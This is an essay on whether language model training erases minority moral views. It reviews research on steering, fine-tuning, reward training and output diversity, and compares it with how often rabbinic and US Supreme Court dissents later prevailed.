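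The answer most Nigerians give to a question may be a minority answer worldwide, and in that sense the method reached some minority views. But the test counted only the most common answer in the named group as correct. If 55% of Nigerians gave one answer and 45% gave another, the second answer was marked wrong. It is also unclear how much of the result came from naming the group in the prompt and how much from anything the model had kept about its members' reasons.

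### Steering with fifty examples

Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025), in *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, tried to change a model's point of view with very little data and without changing its weights. They ran a base model on the same inputs twice, once with a comment from a particular perspective and once without. They compared the two internal states using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks internal states down into many separate features. They averaged the difference over 50 examples to get a steering vector, which they added to the model's internal state as it answered new questions.

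On GlobalOpinionQA, the score is the distance between the model's spread of answers and the spread in the real survey, and it is zero when the two match. Steering cut this distance from 0.345 to 0.291 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.414 to 0.289 for Gemma-2-9B. Feedback on every question lowered it further, to about 0.24 for both models. The distance takes minority opinions into account, because a model that gives no probability to an opinion held by 20% of respondents will do worse than one that gives it 20%.

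A smaller distance does not prove that a model has learned the minority's opinion. With three examples in its prompt and no steering, Gemma reached almost the same distance, 0.290, but it identified the most common answer only about 1% of the time. A model can get closer to a survey by spreading its answers more evenly, whether or not it knows who holds which opinion. Luo and colleagues do not report separate results for the less popular answers.

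They also tested two legal tasks, recognizing hate speech and recognizing misinformation that could have legal consequences. When steered towards these standards, Llama raised far fewer false alarms, and its accuracy on hate speech rose from 45% to 85%, while Gemma's fell from 81% to 50%. The hate-speech definitions ranged from social media companies' rules to criminal law. The model answered "no" most often when steered towards the narrowest, advocating genocide. That is a sensible response to a specific standard, but none of these definitions is a dissent. Luo and colleagues concluded that steering had not improved the model's understanding of the tasks. It appears to have changed how readily the model answered "yes".

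### Fine-tuning a model to take up a perspective

Training with many examples produced larger gains. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to reason step by step from a given perspective before answering. In the Value Kaleidoscope dataset, the model decides whether a value such as autonomy supports an action, opposes it or does neither. In OpinionQA, it predicts the most common survey answer among a particular group of Americans.

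The best method was reinforcement learning that gave the model one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise. On Value Kaleidoscope, it raised Llama's accuracy from 62.4% to 81.1% and Qwen's from 65.5% to 81.3%. On OpinionQA, it raised Llama's from 53.5% to 72.3% and Qwen's from 55.7% to 70.2%. With this method, Llama matched other kinds of fine-tuning using only 10% to 20% of the training examples on Value Kaleidoscope and 25% to 30% on OpinionQA.

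Value Kaleidoscope has 218,000 pairs of situations and values, so a tenth of them would still be many thousands of examples. Training on that many could teach a model things it had never learned from the corpus, and the experiment cannot distinguish this from drawing out what was already there. A gain from four labels for Nigeria is better evidence of latent capacity than a much larger gain from thousands of examples.

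OpinionQA is again limited as evidence about minority views, because it counts only each group's most common answer. Value Kaleidoscope is more promising, because it can count opposite answers to the same dilemma as correct. In one example, pulling a lever would divert a trolley away from a group of people but kill someone else. The trained Llama model supported pulling the lever when the value was minimizing harm and opposed it when the value was autonomy, and the benchmark counted both answers as correct. A model that could give only the popular answer would get one of them wrong. But nearly everyone values autonomy and minimizing harm to some degree, and opposing an action because of one value is not the same as adopting the outlook of a group that rejects the usual answer.

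The model's reasons were less reliable than its answers. In the trolley example, it reasoned that autonomy supported pulling the lever "with some reservations", then chose the opposing answer. When Zhang and colleagues gave another model only the reasoning and asked it to infer the answer, it matched the trained Llama's answer 77.3% of the time on Value Kaleidoscope and 70.3% on OpinionQA. They attribute much of the mismatch to reasoning that considers several perspectives at once. Training rewarded only the final answer, so it did little to make the reasons match. This is a serious weakness for anyone hoping to recover a dissent from a model, because persuading a later court takes the dissenter's argument as well as the vote.

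## The case that training loses minority moral views

Much of the evidence for latent capacity came from base models. But most people use post-trained models, and the argument that training loses minority views is mainly about post-training. A model may learn a dissent from the corpus, then lose it when developers train it to give answers that most people approve of.

### How reward training narrows a model

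Reward training raises the probability of answers that a scoring program rates highly, but developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the probabilities the model started with. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard result for the best possible balance between score and penalty:

new probability of an answer ∝ its base probability × exp(β × its reward)

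The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each product by the total makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to one. The number β sets the strength of the training. A larger β weakens the penalty, so differences in reward count for more.

Suppose a model gives the usual answer to a moral question 90% of the time and a dissenting answer 10% of the time, and the dissenting answer earns one point less reward. At β = 1, training lowers the odds of the dissenting answer from 1:9 to about 1:24, a probability of about 3.9%. At β = 5, training divides the odds by about 148, and the probability falls to about 0.07%.

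In theory, training never removes the dissent entirely, because a finite reward gap cannot reduce a positive probability to zero. In practice, the dissent appears in about one in 10 answers from the starting model but only about one in 1,300 after training at β = 5.

A user can also ask for the dissent by name. Suppose the starting model then gives it 95% of the time. If the scoring program still marks it one point below the usual answer, its probability falls to about 87% at β = 1 and to about 11% at β = 5. If the program instead rewards the model for doing what the user asked, the probability rises. We can't use the formula to predict which will happen in a real model, because it treats each prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on ordinary questions may change how it responds to a request for the dissent.

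Training on example answers is harsher on minority views in the ideal case. If a model sees only the approved answer to a question, its penalty is lowest when it gives that answer a probability of one, which leaves no probability for the dissenting answer.

The size of the reward gap depends on how the scoring program treats disagreement among the people whose judgments it was trained on. Dierking and colleagues simulated annotators who favoured one side on 75% of the questions and the other side on the remaining 25%. The scoring programs trained on these judgments preferred the majority's side on at least 83% of questions in every test, and usually on more than 95%. At the strongest setting, models trained with these programs took the majority's side by default on 93% of questions, compared with 92% when the annotators were unanimous. With a 55–45 split, they did so on 70%. A dissenting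 quarter therefore had almost no effect on the default answers, much as a judge's dissent does not appear when a court issues a single judgment for all its members.

### Training models towards one side

Dierking and colleagues trained models to take one side and tested them during training to find out what happens when a user does ask for the other view. Their questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions with two possible actions each. The set covers six dimensions, each with two opposite poles, from Geert Hofstede's research on differences between national cultures: acceptance of authority, individualism, avoidance of uncertainty, competitive achievement, long-term thinking and indulgence. One question about authority, for example, is whether you should defend your view when you disagree with a team leader or defer to the leader's experience.

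The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. For each dimension, they trained one copy of each model towards each pole, making twelve runs per model. They kept back about half the questions for testing, including every question about work or family.

They measured default behaviour, steerability and recognition at intervals. In the steering test, the prompt described one pole as a principle and told the model to follow it without exception. A question counted as steerable only if the model gave the requested answer for both poles, so a model that always gave the same answer would score zero. In the recognition test, the model had to identify which of the two answers expressed the pole described, and had to be right for both poles.

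Default behaviour changed first. Early in the first pass through the example answers, all three models took the trained side on nearly every test question. Steerability and recognition declined as training went on. The share of questions on which Llama-3.1 could be steered fell from 88% to 27% after 48 training steps, and to 0.9% after three passes. The results for work and family, which the training had left out, were almost the same, so the models had evidently learned to favour a value and not just a list of answers.

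The researchers repeated the experiment with Pew survey questions on which two groups of Americans hold opposite majority views. One pair was very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans, and the other was atheists and Protestants. They then trained the one-sided models further on the recognition task alone. The table shows average results on questions the models had not seen in training.

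| Questions and stage of training | Default answers on the trained side | Recognition | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural values (Llama-3.1), at the start | 50% | 76% | 88% |
| after one-sided training | 100% | 11% | 0.9% |
| after recognition training | 90% | 94% | 95% |
| Political survey questions, at the start | 50% | 13% | 46% |
| after one-sided training | 93% | 33% | 31% |
| after recognition training | 90% | 64% | 66% |
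| Religious survey questions, at the start | 50% | 14% | 42% |
| after one-sided training | 89% | 19% | 32% |
| after recognition training | 89% | 78% | 78% |

The starting figure for default answers is always 50% because it averages runs towards opposite sides. It therefore doesn't show that, on the political questions, the model already took the liberal group's position 82% of the time before the experiment began.

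The loss was much smaller when the models answered in their own words. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated Llama-3.1's answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 means the answer fully takes the requested side. When the prompt asked for the side opposed by training, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. So a model that almost never chose the opposing answer when given two options could still argue for it, though less firmly. This matters for dissents because a later reader wants the argument more than a choice between A and B.

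The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 mini by direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate scoring program. The model's default answers moved almost completely to the trained side at every strength of training, but more than 80% of the questions remained steerable at the weakest setting, compared with less than 25% at the strongest. After weak training, a model can thus default to one side while largely keeping the ability to take the other.

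Reward training on Llama-3.1 gave less consistent results. In multiple choice, steerability fell faster at higher β, as expected from the formula. In free text it depended on how long training lasted, and the models trained at the lowest β were slightly less steerable at the end than those trained at the highest. Some of these models also gave little probability to either permitted answer, which makes their multiple-choice scores hard to trust.

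Dierking and colleagues don't claim that their models resemble commercial ones, which developers train towards many goals at once. One of their results suggests that the usual process is less damaging. When they received GPT-4.1 mini, it had already been through OpenAI's post-training and would still readily take either side on the six dimensions. But they also cite earlier work by Taylor Sorensen and others, who found released assistants less steerable than their base models across a broad range of tasks.

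### Failure to recognize the other side

A model that won't take the requested side may not recognize which answer belongs to that side, or it may recognize the answer and still not give it. Dierking and colleagues compared the steering and recognition tests question by question. Recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed, and steering rarely succeeded without recognition. The model recognized the right answer but gave the other one in only a small share of cases. This looks like strong evidence that training destroys knowledge of the losing side.

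The recovery after recognition training is evidence against the claim that training loses minority moral views. In recognition training, the model read a description of one side and picked the matching answer. It was never told to adopt a side, yet steerability rose from 0.9% to 95%, higher than before the one-sided training. On work and family, which this training also left out, steerability reached 94% and 93%. In free text, the models followed instructions to take either side slightly better than they had at the start. Default answers mostly stayed where the one-sided training had put them, although in one of the twelve runs only 35% remained on the trained side.

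If the one-sided training had erased the opposing values, exercises in matching answers to descriptions should not have restored them so fully on new topics. The model seems to have kept its knowledge of both sides but lost the tendency to use it, as defenders of latent capacity would predict.

The recognition scores support the same reading. A model that guessed at random would be right about both poles on a quarter of the questions, and Llama-3.1 scored 11% after one-sided training. A model can score that far below chance only by often giving the same answer to both versions of the question, even though the prompt states that the question is not about the model's own preference. At the start of the political experiment, the model could follow both groups on 46% of the questions but recognize both on only 13%, so it didn't need to pass the recognition test to follow instructions. The test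 may partly measure how strongly the model's default answer interferes with other tasks.

The recovery has other explanations, though. Dierking and colleagues point out that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so the model may have learned to use the description in the prompt. Each run also included about 3,000 training steps, enough to teach the model something new, although most of the improvement came early. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so nobody knows how much the figures would vary between runs.

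The opposing views in these tests are also common. Billions of people put their group before themselves, and a model's training data will include a great deal of their writing. It contains much less about why Beit Shammai thought the evening Shema should be recited lying down. Views that appear rarely in the data may not survive one-sided training as well, and we can't tell from the experiment whether they do.

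### Where ordinary post-training narrows answers

One-sided training is artificial, but developers' normal training also makes answers more alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced this in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developer released a copy after every training stage. They compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks and had each version answer every prompt 16 times. They measured diversity by using a second program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then averaging the distances between the 16 lists.

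Two of the three lines of training ended with about a third of the base model's diversity. The Think models, which reason before they answer, lost 62% of it in the first stage, when they imitated about 2.3 million answers written by two other models. The next stage, training on pairs of better and worse answers, removed another 4%, and reward training then restored 4%. The Instruct models, which answer directly and learned from a wider range of sources, lost 38% in the first stage, 23% in the second and 5% in the third.

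In the third line, developers applied reward training directly to the base model and skipped the other stages. These models kept 93% of the original diversity on average. So reward training does not always narrow a model much, and the choice of example answers may matter more. But the rewards in this line were mostly for mathematics, code and following instructions, so they did little to discourage any moral view. The models were also much weaker assistants, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

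The Think models lost the most diversity on tasks where people's views and beliefs matter. They lost 78% on PRISM, a collection of conversations on contested subjects, and 79% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Telling the Think models to answer without reasoning first did not restore the diversity.

Some of the lost answers were wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one set of programming tasks, but 83% remained on an instruction-following test. Moral questions have no answer key, so nobody can separate lost errors from lost dissent in the same way.

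A narrower set of answers may still contain several positions. On PRISM, a contradiction-detection program found that the Think models' answers still tended to contradict each other, and that the Instruct models' answers did so less. The contradictions could mean that the Think models' answers still include more than one moral position, or that the models are inconsistent. Karouzos and colleagues say that their measures can't identify which perspectives a model has lost. They also didn't ask the models to take up a perspective, so their study is about default behaviour.

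### Rare perspectives in generated book reviews

Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) come closer to showing which opinions go missing. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, they compared readers' book reviews on Goodreads with reviews by five models. They took 1,000 human reviews of each of 100 popular books and grouped sentences that made similar points, which they called aspects. They then sorted whole reviews into five groups, called perspectives, by their mix of aspects.

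Another set of human reviews covered 97.6% of the perspectives. Reviews by the models covered between 28.5% and 51.6%, depending on the model and the prompt. Many sets of generated reviews therefore expressed only one or two of the five perspectives. The models did much better on aspects, covering up to 97.9% of them, but rarely combined them as different readers do. Even when a model covered the rarer aspects, it mentioned them less often than people did.

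The models also tended to rate the books higher than the readers did. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 mini gave an average of 4.07 stars out of five, compared with the readers' 3.52, and its ratings varied less than half as much as theirs.

Majer and colleagues conclude that the Olmo models were trained on enough book reviews to reproduce the variety of perspectives in them. They searched a large collection of web text that forms part of the models' training corpus and estimated that it contained about 150,000 Goodreads reviews. Their conclusion is plausible for book reviews in general, but less so for a particular book. Only 77 of the 100 books appeared. The collection had 612 pages devoted to single reviews, or about eight for each of those 77 books, though other pages also contained reviews. A reader's unusual opinion of one novel may never have been in the corpus.

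Opinions of novels are not moral views either, and a division into five groups is too coarse to isolate a very rare view. But the study shows that a model can cover a subject thoroughly while leaving out most of the positions people take on it. A model could discuss scripture, practice and robbers in the dispute over the Shema without ever taking Beit Shammai's position.

### What personas add

The most common way to widen a model's answers is to give it a persona, a description of a person whose point of view it should take. Majer and colleagues gave each model 300 personas and had it write one review as each. This raised Gemini 2.5's coverage of aspects from 71.8% to 97.9%, but its coverage of perspectives only from 28.5% to 33.8%. GPT-4.1 mini's coverage of perspectives rose more, from 35.9% to 50.4%, while the smallest model, Olmo 2 1B, did worse with personas than without them.

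Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested whether personas reproduce how a group's opinions relate to one another. They used 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study repeated every few years, and ten groups, such as Germans, women, conservatives and older people. A small model, phi-3, answered every question 500 times for each group, prompted with a sentence naming the group to speak for. They compared its answers with those of OpinionGPT, a set of models other researchers had fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of each group.

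They first compared the model's spread of answers with the real one on each question separately. Then they checked the relationships between questions. For example, if groups that put more weight on family also have more respect for authority, the imitated groups should show the same link. Fine-tuning came closer on separate questions, and personas did slightly better on the relationships, but neither method matched the human pattern. A model can therefore look accurate on every question and still misrepresent the outlook behind the answers.

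This seems to conflict with the earlier finding by Mahbub and colleagues that a model predicted groups' answers better from a set of opinions that fitted together. Their model was much larger, though, and their score counted correct answers to single questions. The comparison by Williams and colleagues also uses the average answers of ten broad groups, so it leaves out differences within each group. A demographic label is a poor way to ask for a dissent. A prompt describing a white Kentuckian from a slaveholding family would be unlikely to produce Harlan's opinion in *Plessy*. A prompt giving his name or his argument would be more likely to work, but the study tested only group labels.

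### Training that keeps the variety

If the loss happens in post-training, developers may be able to prevent it by changing post-training. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, did this with short tags describing a text's topic, setting, people and so on. They put these tags before each passage while training a base model. In post-training, the model saw similar tags before each example answer but received no penalty for predicting them badly, so the training did not push it to change the probabilities it assigned to tags. The finished model first produced tags and then an answer to fit them.

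They measured diversity by how much generated stories varied in features such as genre, location and characters. Ordinary post-training reduced a 2.5-billion-parameter model's score from 8.56 to 6.88. With the tags, the score was 8.30, about 85% of the way back to the original. The method worked much less well when the tags were used only in post-training, or when the model answered without producing tags first.

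These results are some evidence that labels in the corpus, like the names Rabbi Judah wanted on rejected opinions, help a model keep different kinds of text apart. But Springer and colleagues tested stories and conversation, not moral positions, and their tags did not record whether an opinion had won or lost.

They also found that among the Qwen and Llama models they compared, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger base models told more varied stories, while larger post-trained models told less varied ones. Most of the other experiments described here used small or mid-sized models, so they may understate how much default answers narrow in the largest ones. Larger models also learn more from the corpus, and none of these studies shows whether the largest ones lose steerability as well.

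Dierking and colleagues propose a more direct remedy. The developer decides how often each position should appear in the model's answers to a contested question and adds a penalty for departing from that target. If training finds the best possible balance, the share of each position becomes:

new share ∝ (share after ordinary reward training)^(1−α) × (target share)^α, where α = β / (β + η)

A smaller η means a stronger penalty for missing the target. In the earlier example, a dissent with a base probability of 10% fell to 0.07% at β = 5. With a target of 10% and η = 1, it would fall only to about 4.6%, and no increase in β would take it below about 3.9%. The method changes only how often each position appears. Within a position, the model still favours the highest-reward answers, so in principle it gives the dissent in its best-scoring form.

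A second model rates where each answer falls on a seven-point scale between two poles, and training pushes the overall spread of ratings towards a target. Dierking and colleagues call this stance-distribution matching. In two trials on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, they rewarded one side of one dimension while setting a target for another. The rewarded side rose from 43% to 97% of default answers in one trial and from 82% to 91% in the other. On the dimension with a target, the gap between the ratings and the target, measured by a statistic that is zero for a perfect match, fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one trial and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other, where much of the improvement came from the model giving fewer neutral answers.

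These trials provide little evidence about rare views, because both targets split the answers equally between the two poles. The training program estimates the spread from roughly the last 256 judged answers, and a position with a target of 1% would appear only two or three times among them. The target also applies to all the relevant questions together, so a model could meet it by always taking one side on some questions and always the other side on the rest. A user who asked one of those questions repeatedly would never see the dissent. Dierking and colleagues leave the question of whether the method keeps a model steerable for later work.

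## How often recorded dissents prevail, and why

Losing a minority view from a language model would matter more if minority views often went on to win. Nobody can count how often they have across all of moral history, but the rabbis and the US Supreme Court both kept records good enough for rough figures. In both records, minority views usually did not prevail later.

### The fate of Beit Shammai's rulings

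Most of Beit Shammai's rulings never became law. Safrai counted more than 350 disputes between the two schools, and Eduyot 1:12-14 lists four, or about 1%, in which Beit Hillel changed its mind and taught as Beit Shammai did.

Two of the four disputes concerned a woman who came home from abroad and said that her husband had died. Beit Hillel would believe her only if she was returning from the harvest, because the rule had first arisen in such a case. Beit Shammai answered that the harvest was merely where the case had happened, and Beit Hillel agreed. But Beit Hillel then said that she could remarry but could not collect the payment her marriage contract promised. Beit Shammai objected that Beit Hillel would then be trusting her word on the graver matter, a marriage that would be adulterous if she was wrong, but not on the lighter matter of money. When Beit Hillel replied that her husband's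 brothers could not inherit on her word either, Beit Shammai quoted the contract, which promised her the money once she was free to marry someone else. Beit Hillel gave way again. The third was a technical dispute about whether a clay vessel protects its contents from the impurity of a corpse.

The fourth concerned a man who was half slave and half free, as could happen when two partners owned him and one freed his share. Beit Hillel ruled that he should work one day for his master and the next for himself. In an exchange recorded in both Eduyot and Gittin 4:5, Beit Shammai replied that this helped the master but not the man, who could not marry a slave because he was half free or a free woman because he was half slave. They argued from Isaiah 45:18 that God made the world to be inhabited, so the man had to be able to have children. A court should therefore force the master to free him, and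 the man should sign a bond for half his value. Beit Hillel accepted this too. Beit Shammai argued from the slave's interests, but their solution left slavery in place and made the man pay for his freedom.

In all four disputes, Beit Shammai won by persuading its opponents in person, so no later court had to find its opinion in a text. The losing opinion that these passages preserve is Beit Hillel's original one.

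The clearest revival of a recorded dissent concerns the sukkah. The Mishnah describes a man who sits with his head and most of his body inside the booth while his table stands in the house. Beit Hillel accepted this and Beit Shammai did not. Around 300 CE, long after the schools had disappeared, Rabbi Samuel bar Rav Isaac ruled that the booth must hold the table as well (Sukkah 3a). In one version, Rabbi Abba says that this is Beit Shammai's view and tells his listener not to budge from it. Joseph Caro's code of law still follows the ruling.

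Beit Hillel's rule on divorce remained the law, but Beit Shammai's condition became advice. Maimonides wrote in his laws of divorce that a man should not divorce his first wife unless he has found unseemly conduct in her. A count of rulings would miss this kind of partial success.

A late tradition, usually traced to the sixteenth-century kabbalist Isaac Luria, holds that the law will follow Beit Shammai in the messianic age. This suggests that some Jews saw the school's losing rulings as postponed rather than mistaken, though it can't be counted as a case of a dissent prevailing.

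### Counting dissents in later opinions

Larger samples exist for the Supreme Court. Hinkle and Nelson (2017), in *How to Lose Cases and Influence People*, collected citations to dissents from the text of the Court's majority opinions. According to SCOTUSblog's *Academic highlight*, 923 of the 5,795 dissenting opinions they examined from 1937 to 2014 (16%) were cited without disagreement by at least one later majority. Quartz's *A new study makes the case for being a sore loser* gives 17% for dissents cited at all by a later majority, so the extra percentage point is presumably dissents that majorities cited only to reject.

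Citation is a weak form of success because a later majority may quote a dissent on a side issue, or use its account of the facts, while leaving the original decision in place. The figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on how many dissents later majorities openly relied on than to the share that prevailed.

In *When Dissents Matter*, Corley, Steigerwalt and Ward use original data and the Justices' private papers to examine how a dissent affects the majority opinion in its own case and how past dissents affect later majorities. They conclude that majorities engage with dissents that particularly threaten their opinions, and that careful dissenting arguments can persuade them. If so, some dissents change the law as soon as the Court announces its decision, because the majority has already answered them or adjusted its reasoning. Such a dissent may leave nothing for a later Court to adopt,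 so a count of citations would make it look like a failure.

The best place to look for a dissent's influence is the later decision that overrules the majority it opposed. Smelcer (2015) used this approach in *The Evolution of Dissent in the United States Supreme Court*, drawing on lists of overruled decisions from the *Constitution Annotated*, an official commentary on the Constitution, and from a reference book on the Court. She found 148 overruled decisions that had dissents and paired each dissent with the majority opinion that overruled the decision. Of the resulting 288 pairs, she could analyse the 180 where both decisions came after 1945.

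Even here, the later majority cited the paired dissent in only about 40% of cases. Smelcer read 74 such citations and classed 46 as positive, 26 as neutral and two as negative. The median discussion was only 162 words long. About a third of the 180 dissents were not cited in any Supreme Court opinion between their publication and the overruling.

This makes Warren's silence about Harlan in *Brown* look ordinary. It is also evidence against a strong version of the view that dissents exist for later courts to use. In most of these cases, a later Court concluded that the old decision was wrong without mentioning the dissenter who had already said so. Some of the overruling majorities may have read the dissent and not cited it. But they were, on average, more conservative than the dissenters, so many may have rejected the same decision for different reasons.

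### A rough base rate

An estimated 3% of dissents eventually prevail, if prevailing means that the Court formally overrules the decision. The estimate comes from dividing Smelcer's 180 dissents by the 5,795 that Hinkle and Nelson collected. The table continues the calculation.

| What later happened to the dissent | Number | Share of 5,795 dissents |
|---|---|---|
| A later majority cited it without disagreeing | 923 | 16% |
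| The Court overruled the decision it opposed | 180 | 3.1% |
| The overruling majority cited it | 74 | 1.3% |
| The overruling majority cited it with approval | 46 | 0.8% |

About one dissent in 30 opposed a decision that the Court later overruled, and fewer than one in 100 also received approving credit from the overruling majority. The first row overlaps with the others.

Counting decisions instead of opinions gives a similar but less certain answer. The Supreme Court issued nearly 28,000 decisions from 1791 to 2004. This estimate assumes that about 20,000 of them came before 1946, in line with the Supreme Court Database, a catalogue that political scientists use. The New Republic reports that the Court decided over 90% of its cases unanimously until the 1940s, so at most about 2,000 of those early decisions would be divided. If 60% of the remaining 8,000 were divided, the total is about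 6,800 divided decisions. Smelcer's 148 overruled decisions are 2.2% of that total.

Both estimates are approximate, and the two data sets do not cover exactly the same years. Counting every overruling as a win for the dissent may make the estimates too high, because a later Court can overrule a decision on grounds the dissenter would have disliked. The estimates also count a dissent from 2010 as a failure if nothing had happened to the decision within a few years, which may make them too low. The overturned decisions in Pew's count had stood for 29 years on average, so some recent dissents will still succeed. In Smelcer's sample, the slowest dissent to succeed was Felix Frankfurter's in a 1947 case about salt machines, which took 59 years, while five others took one year.

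A count of overrulings misses decisions that courts abandon without overruling. For *The Decision to Depart (or Not) from Constitutional Precedent*, Epstein, Landes and Liptak (2015) read the briefs in 628 cases that the Court decided between its 2005 and 2013 terms. They found 558 attacks on earlier decisions, including cases in which one side only warned that the other was attacking a precedent. The Court overruled the precedent in 22 of them (3.9%). It departed from the precedent in some way in 154 (27.6%), by overruling, limiting, criticizing, questioning or distinguishing it. Distinguishing a precedent, which means saying that the new case differs from the old one, may do the precedent little harm. Even so, counting only overrulings probably understates how often the losing side later prevails in part, though nobody knows by how much.

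Divided decisions seem more likely to be overturned than unanimous ones. If 148 of the overturned decisions had dissents, subtracting them from Pew's total of 236 leaves about 90 that were unanimous, or 0.4% of the roughly 21,000 unanimous decisions. The two counts don't match exactly, but even if the true number of overturned unanimous decisions were twice as large, the Court would have overruled divided decisions more than twice as often as unanimous ones. A dissenting vote, even without a written opinion, is a sign that reasonable judges can see the question differently.

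### What predicts a dissent's influence

Hinkle and Nelson thought that later judges can't use a dissent they have forgotten, so they tested whether dissents with memorable language are cited more by later majorities. They used a computer program to count words that express positive and negative emotion, adjusting for words like "complaint", which sound angry in ordinary English but are routine in court. They also counted distinctive words, meaning those in the least used tenth of the Court's vocabulary at the time. Dissents with more negative emotion and more distinctive words received more citations from later majorities. Positive emotion made no significant difference.

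In a 1983 dissent in an abortion case from Akron, Ohio, Sandra Day O'Connor proposed that courts ask whether a restriction places an "undue burden" on the woman. The Court adopted a test of that kind in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 1992, and it stood until *Dobbs* overruled it in 2022. SCOTUSblog reports that her dissent had 55 negative words and 126 distinctive ones, compared with averages of 27 and 31. But it seems unlikely that the Court adopted the test because of the dissent's vocabulary. O'Connor was still on the Court in 1992 and was one of the three authors of the controlling opinion.

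Quartz's conclusion that polite dissenters are forgettable goes too far, as does Hinkle and Nelson's advice that Justices be more caustic, because Justices may write more angrily about the cases that matter most, and important questions are also more likely to return to the Court. Hinkle and Nelson tried to check for this by comparing dissents that end with "I respectfully dissent" and those that end with "I dissent". The ending made no significant difference, but it is a crude measure of how strongly a Justice feels. A line can also become famous without changing the law. Ginsburg's line in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013) about throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet reached a film and social media, but the decision she attacked stands.

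Smelcer, by contrast, found that overruling majorities were more likely to cite and discuss dissents that were clearly written and well grounded in earlier cases. She measured clarity with readability formulas, and legal craftsmanship by the number of authorities a dissent cited and how later opinions treated them. She reasons that a dissent, unlike a precedent, has almost nothing to offer a later Court except its quality. Courts have not tested its rule, but its developed argument can save the later author work. The two findings are compatible, since a judge can remember one dissent for a phrase and build an opinion from the reasoning in another.

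Agreement between the judges also matters, but less than one might expect. Feldman found that in the 2016 to 2018 terms, Elena Kagan's majority opinions cited Scalia's earlier dissents seven times, more than for any other pair of Justices, although Kagan is one of the Court's liberals and Scalia was one of its best-known conservatives.

Epstein and colleagues studied what leads the Court to depart from a precedent. The number of dissents in the original case had no effect once they controlled for other factors, and neither a unanimous vote nor a one-vote margin was a significant predictor. The strongest predictor was criticism from other courts. When no court had treated an attacked precedent negatively in the previous year, the estimated chance that the Court would depart from it was 22%. When 89% of the courts that discussed the precedent treated it negatively, the highest share in the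 data, the chance was 90%.

Other factors had smaller effects. The chance of a departure rose from 36% to 52% if an earlier brief had attacked the same precedent, and from 36% to 50% if a party attacked it directly. It rose from 32% with no concurrences in the original case to 44% with three. Later judges may learn more about a weak argument from a concurring judge's doubts about the reasons than from a dissent by a judge who disliked the result anyway. The chance was 14% if Anthony Kennedy, who held the decisive vote on the Court in those years, had written the precedent, and 36% otherwise.

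Among precedents under attack, the same study found no significant difference in how often the Court overruled constitutional decisions and others. This is a reason to doubt the Justices' frequent claim that they overrule constitutional decisions more readily. But lawyers who believe that claim will bring weaker challenges to constitutional decisions, which would hide a real difference.

The finding on dissents has a similar limit, because the study includes only precedents that somebody had attacked. If a powerful dissent encourages lawyers to attack a decision, the study misses that effect. The New Republic adds that lower-court judges often use a dissent to avoid following the majority. In that case the dissent would work partly through lower-court criticism, and a statistical model that controls for such criticism would leave out that part of the dissent's effect. The evidence fits a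 modest role for dissents, in which they supply arguments to the lawyers and lower courts whose complaints then move the Supreme Court, but it does not fit the idea that a dissent moves the Court by itself.

### Three reversals

Statistics can't show how a particular dissent prevailed. In three famous pairs of cases, the later Court sided with the earlier dissenter, but it reached that result in different ways.

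In *Minersville School District v. Gobitis* (1940), the Court ruled eight to one that a Pennsylvania school could expel two Jehovah's Witness children for refusing to salute the flag. Only Harlan Stone dissented. Three years later, in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette*, the Court reversed itself, six to three. Three of the six, Hugo Black, William O. Douglas and Frank Murphy, had voted against Stone in 1940 but had said in a 1942 case that they now thought *Gobitis* was wrong. The other three were Stone, by then Chief Justice, and two justices new to the Court, Robert Jackson and Wiley Rutledge.

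Black and Douglas explained that long reflection had changed their minds. After the first decision, they had also seen mobs attack Jehovah's Witnesses in many towns, and newspapers and legal scholars criticize the Court. Stone's colleagues had heard his argument in person and went on working beside him, so their change of mind is much closer to Beit Hillel's about the half-freed slave than to a later court finding an opinion in a book. Jackson's majority opinion rested on freedom of speech and protected every child, whether or not the child's objection was religious, while Stone had put more weight on the Witnesses' beliefs. That difference may help explain why so few people cite Stone.

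The second route took longer. In *Betts v. Brady* (1942), the Court held six to three that a state had to give a poor defendant a lawyer in a serious criminal case only if special circumstances made a trial without one unfair. Black dissented. In *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), the Court unanimously overruled *Betts*, and Earl Warren assigned the opinion to Black. The New Republic points out that Harlan, Holmes and Brandeis died before the Court accepted their famous dissents, while Black was still on the Court when it accepted his.

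By 1963, only Black and Douglas remained from the Court of 1942. The *Betts* rule had weakened because the Court kept finding special circumstances in the cases that reached it, and most states had begun to provide lawyers anyway. Twenty-two states asked the Court to overrule *Betts*, even though it gave states more freedom. Black could have written much the same opinion in 1963 even if he had not dissented in 1942. His dissent put his position on record, but his long service on the Court and the failure of the old rule in practice seem to have mattered most.

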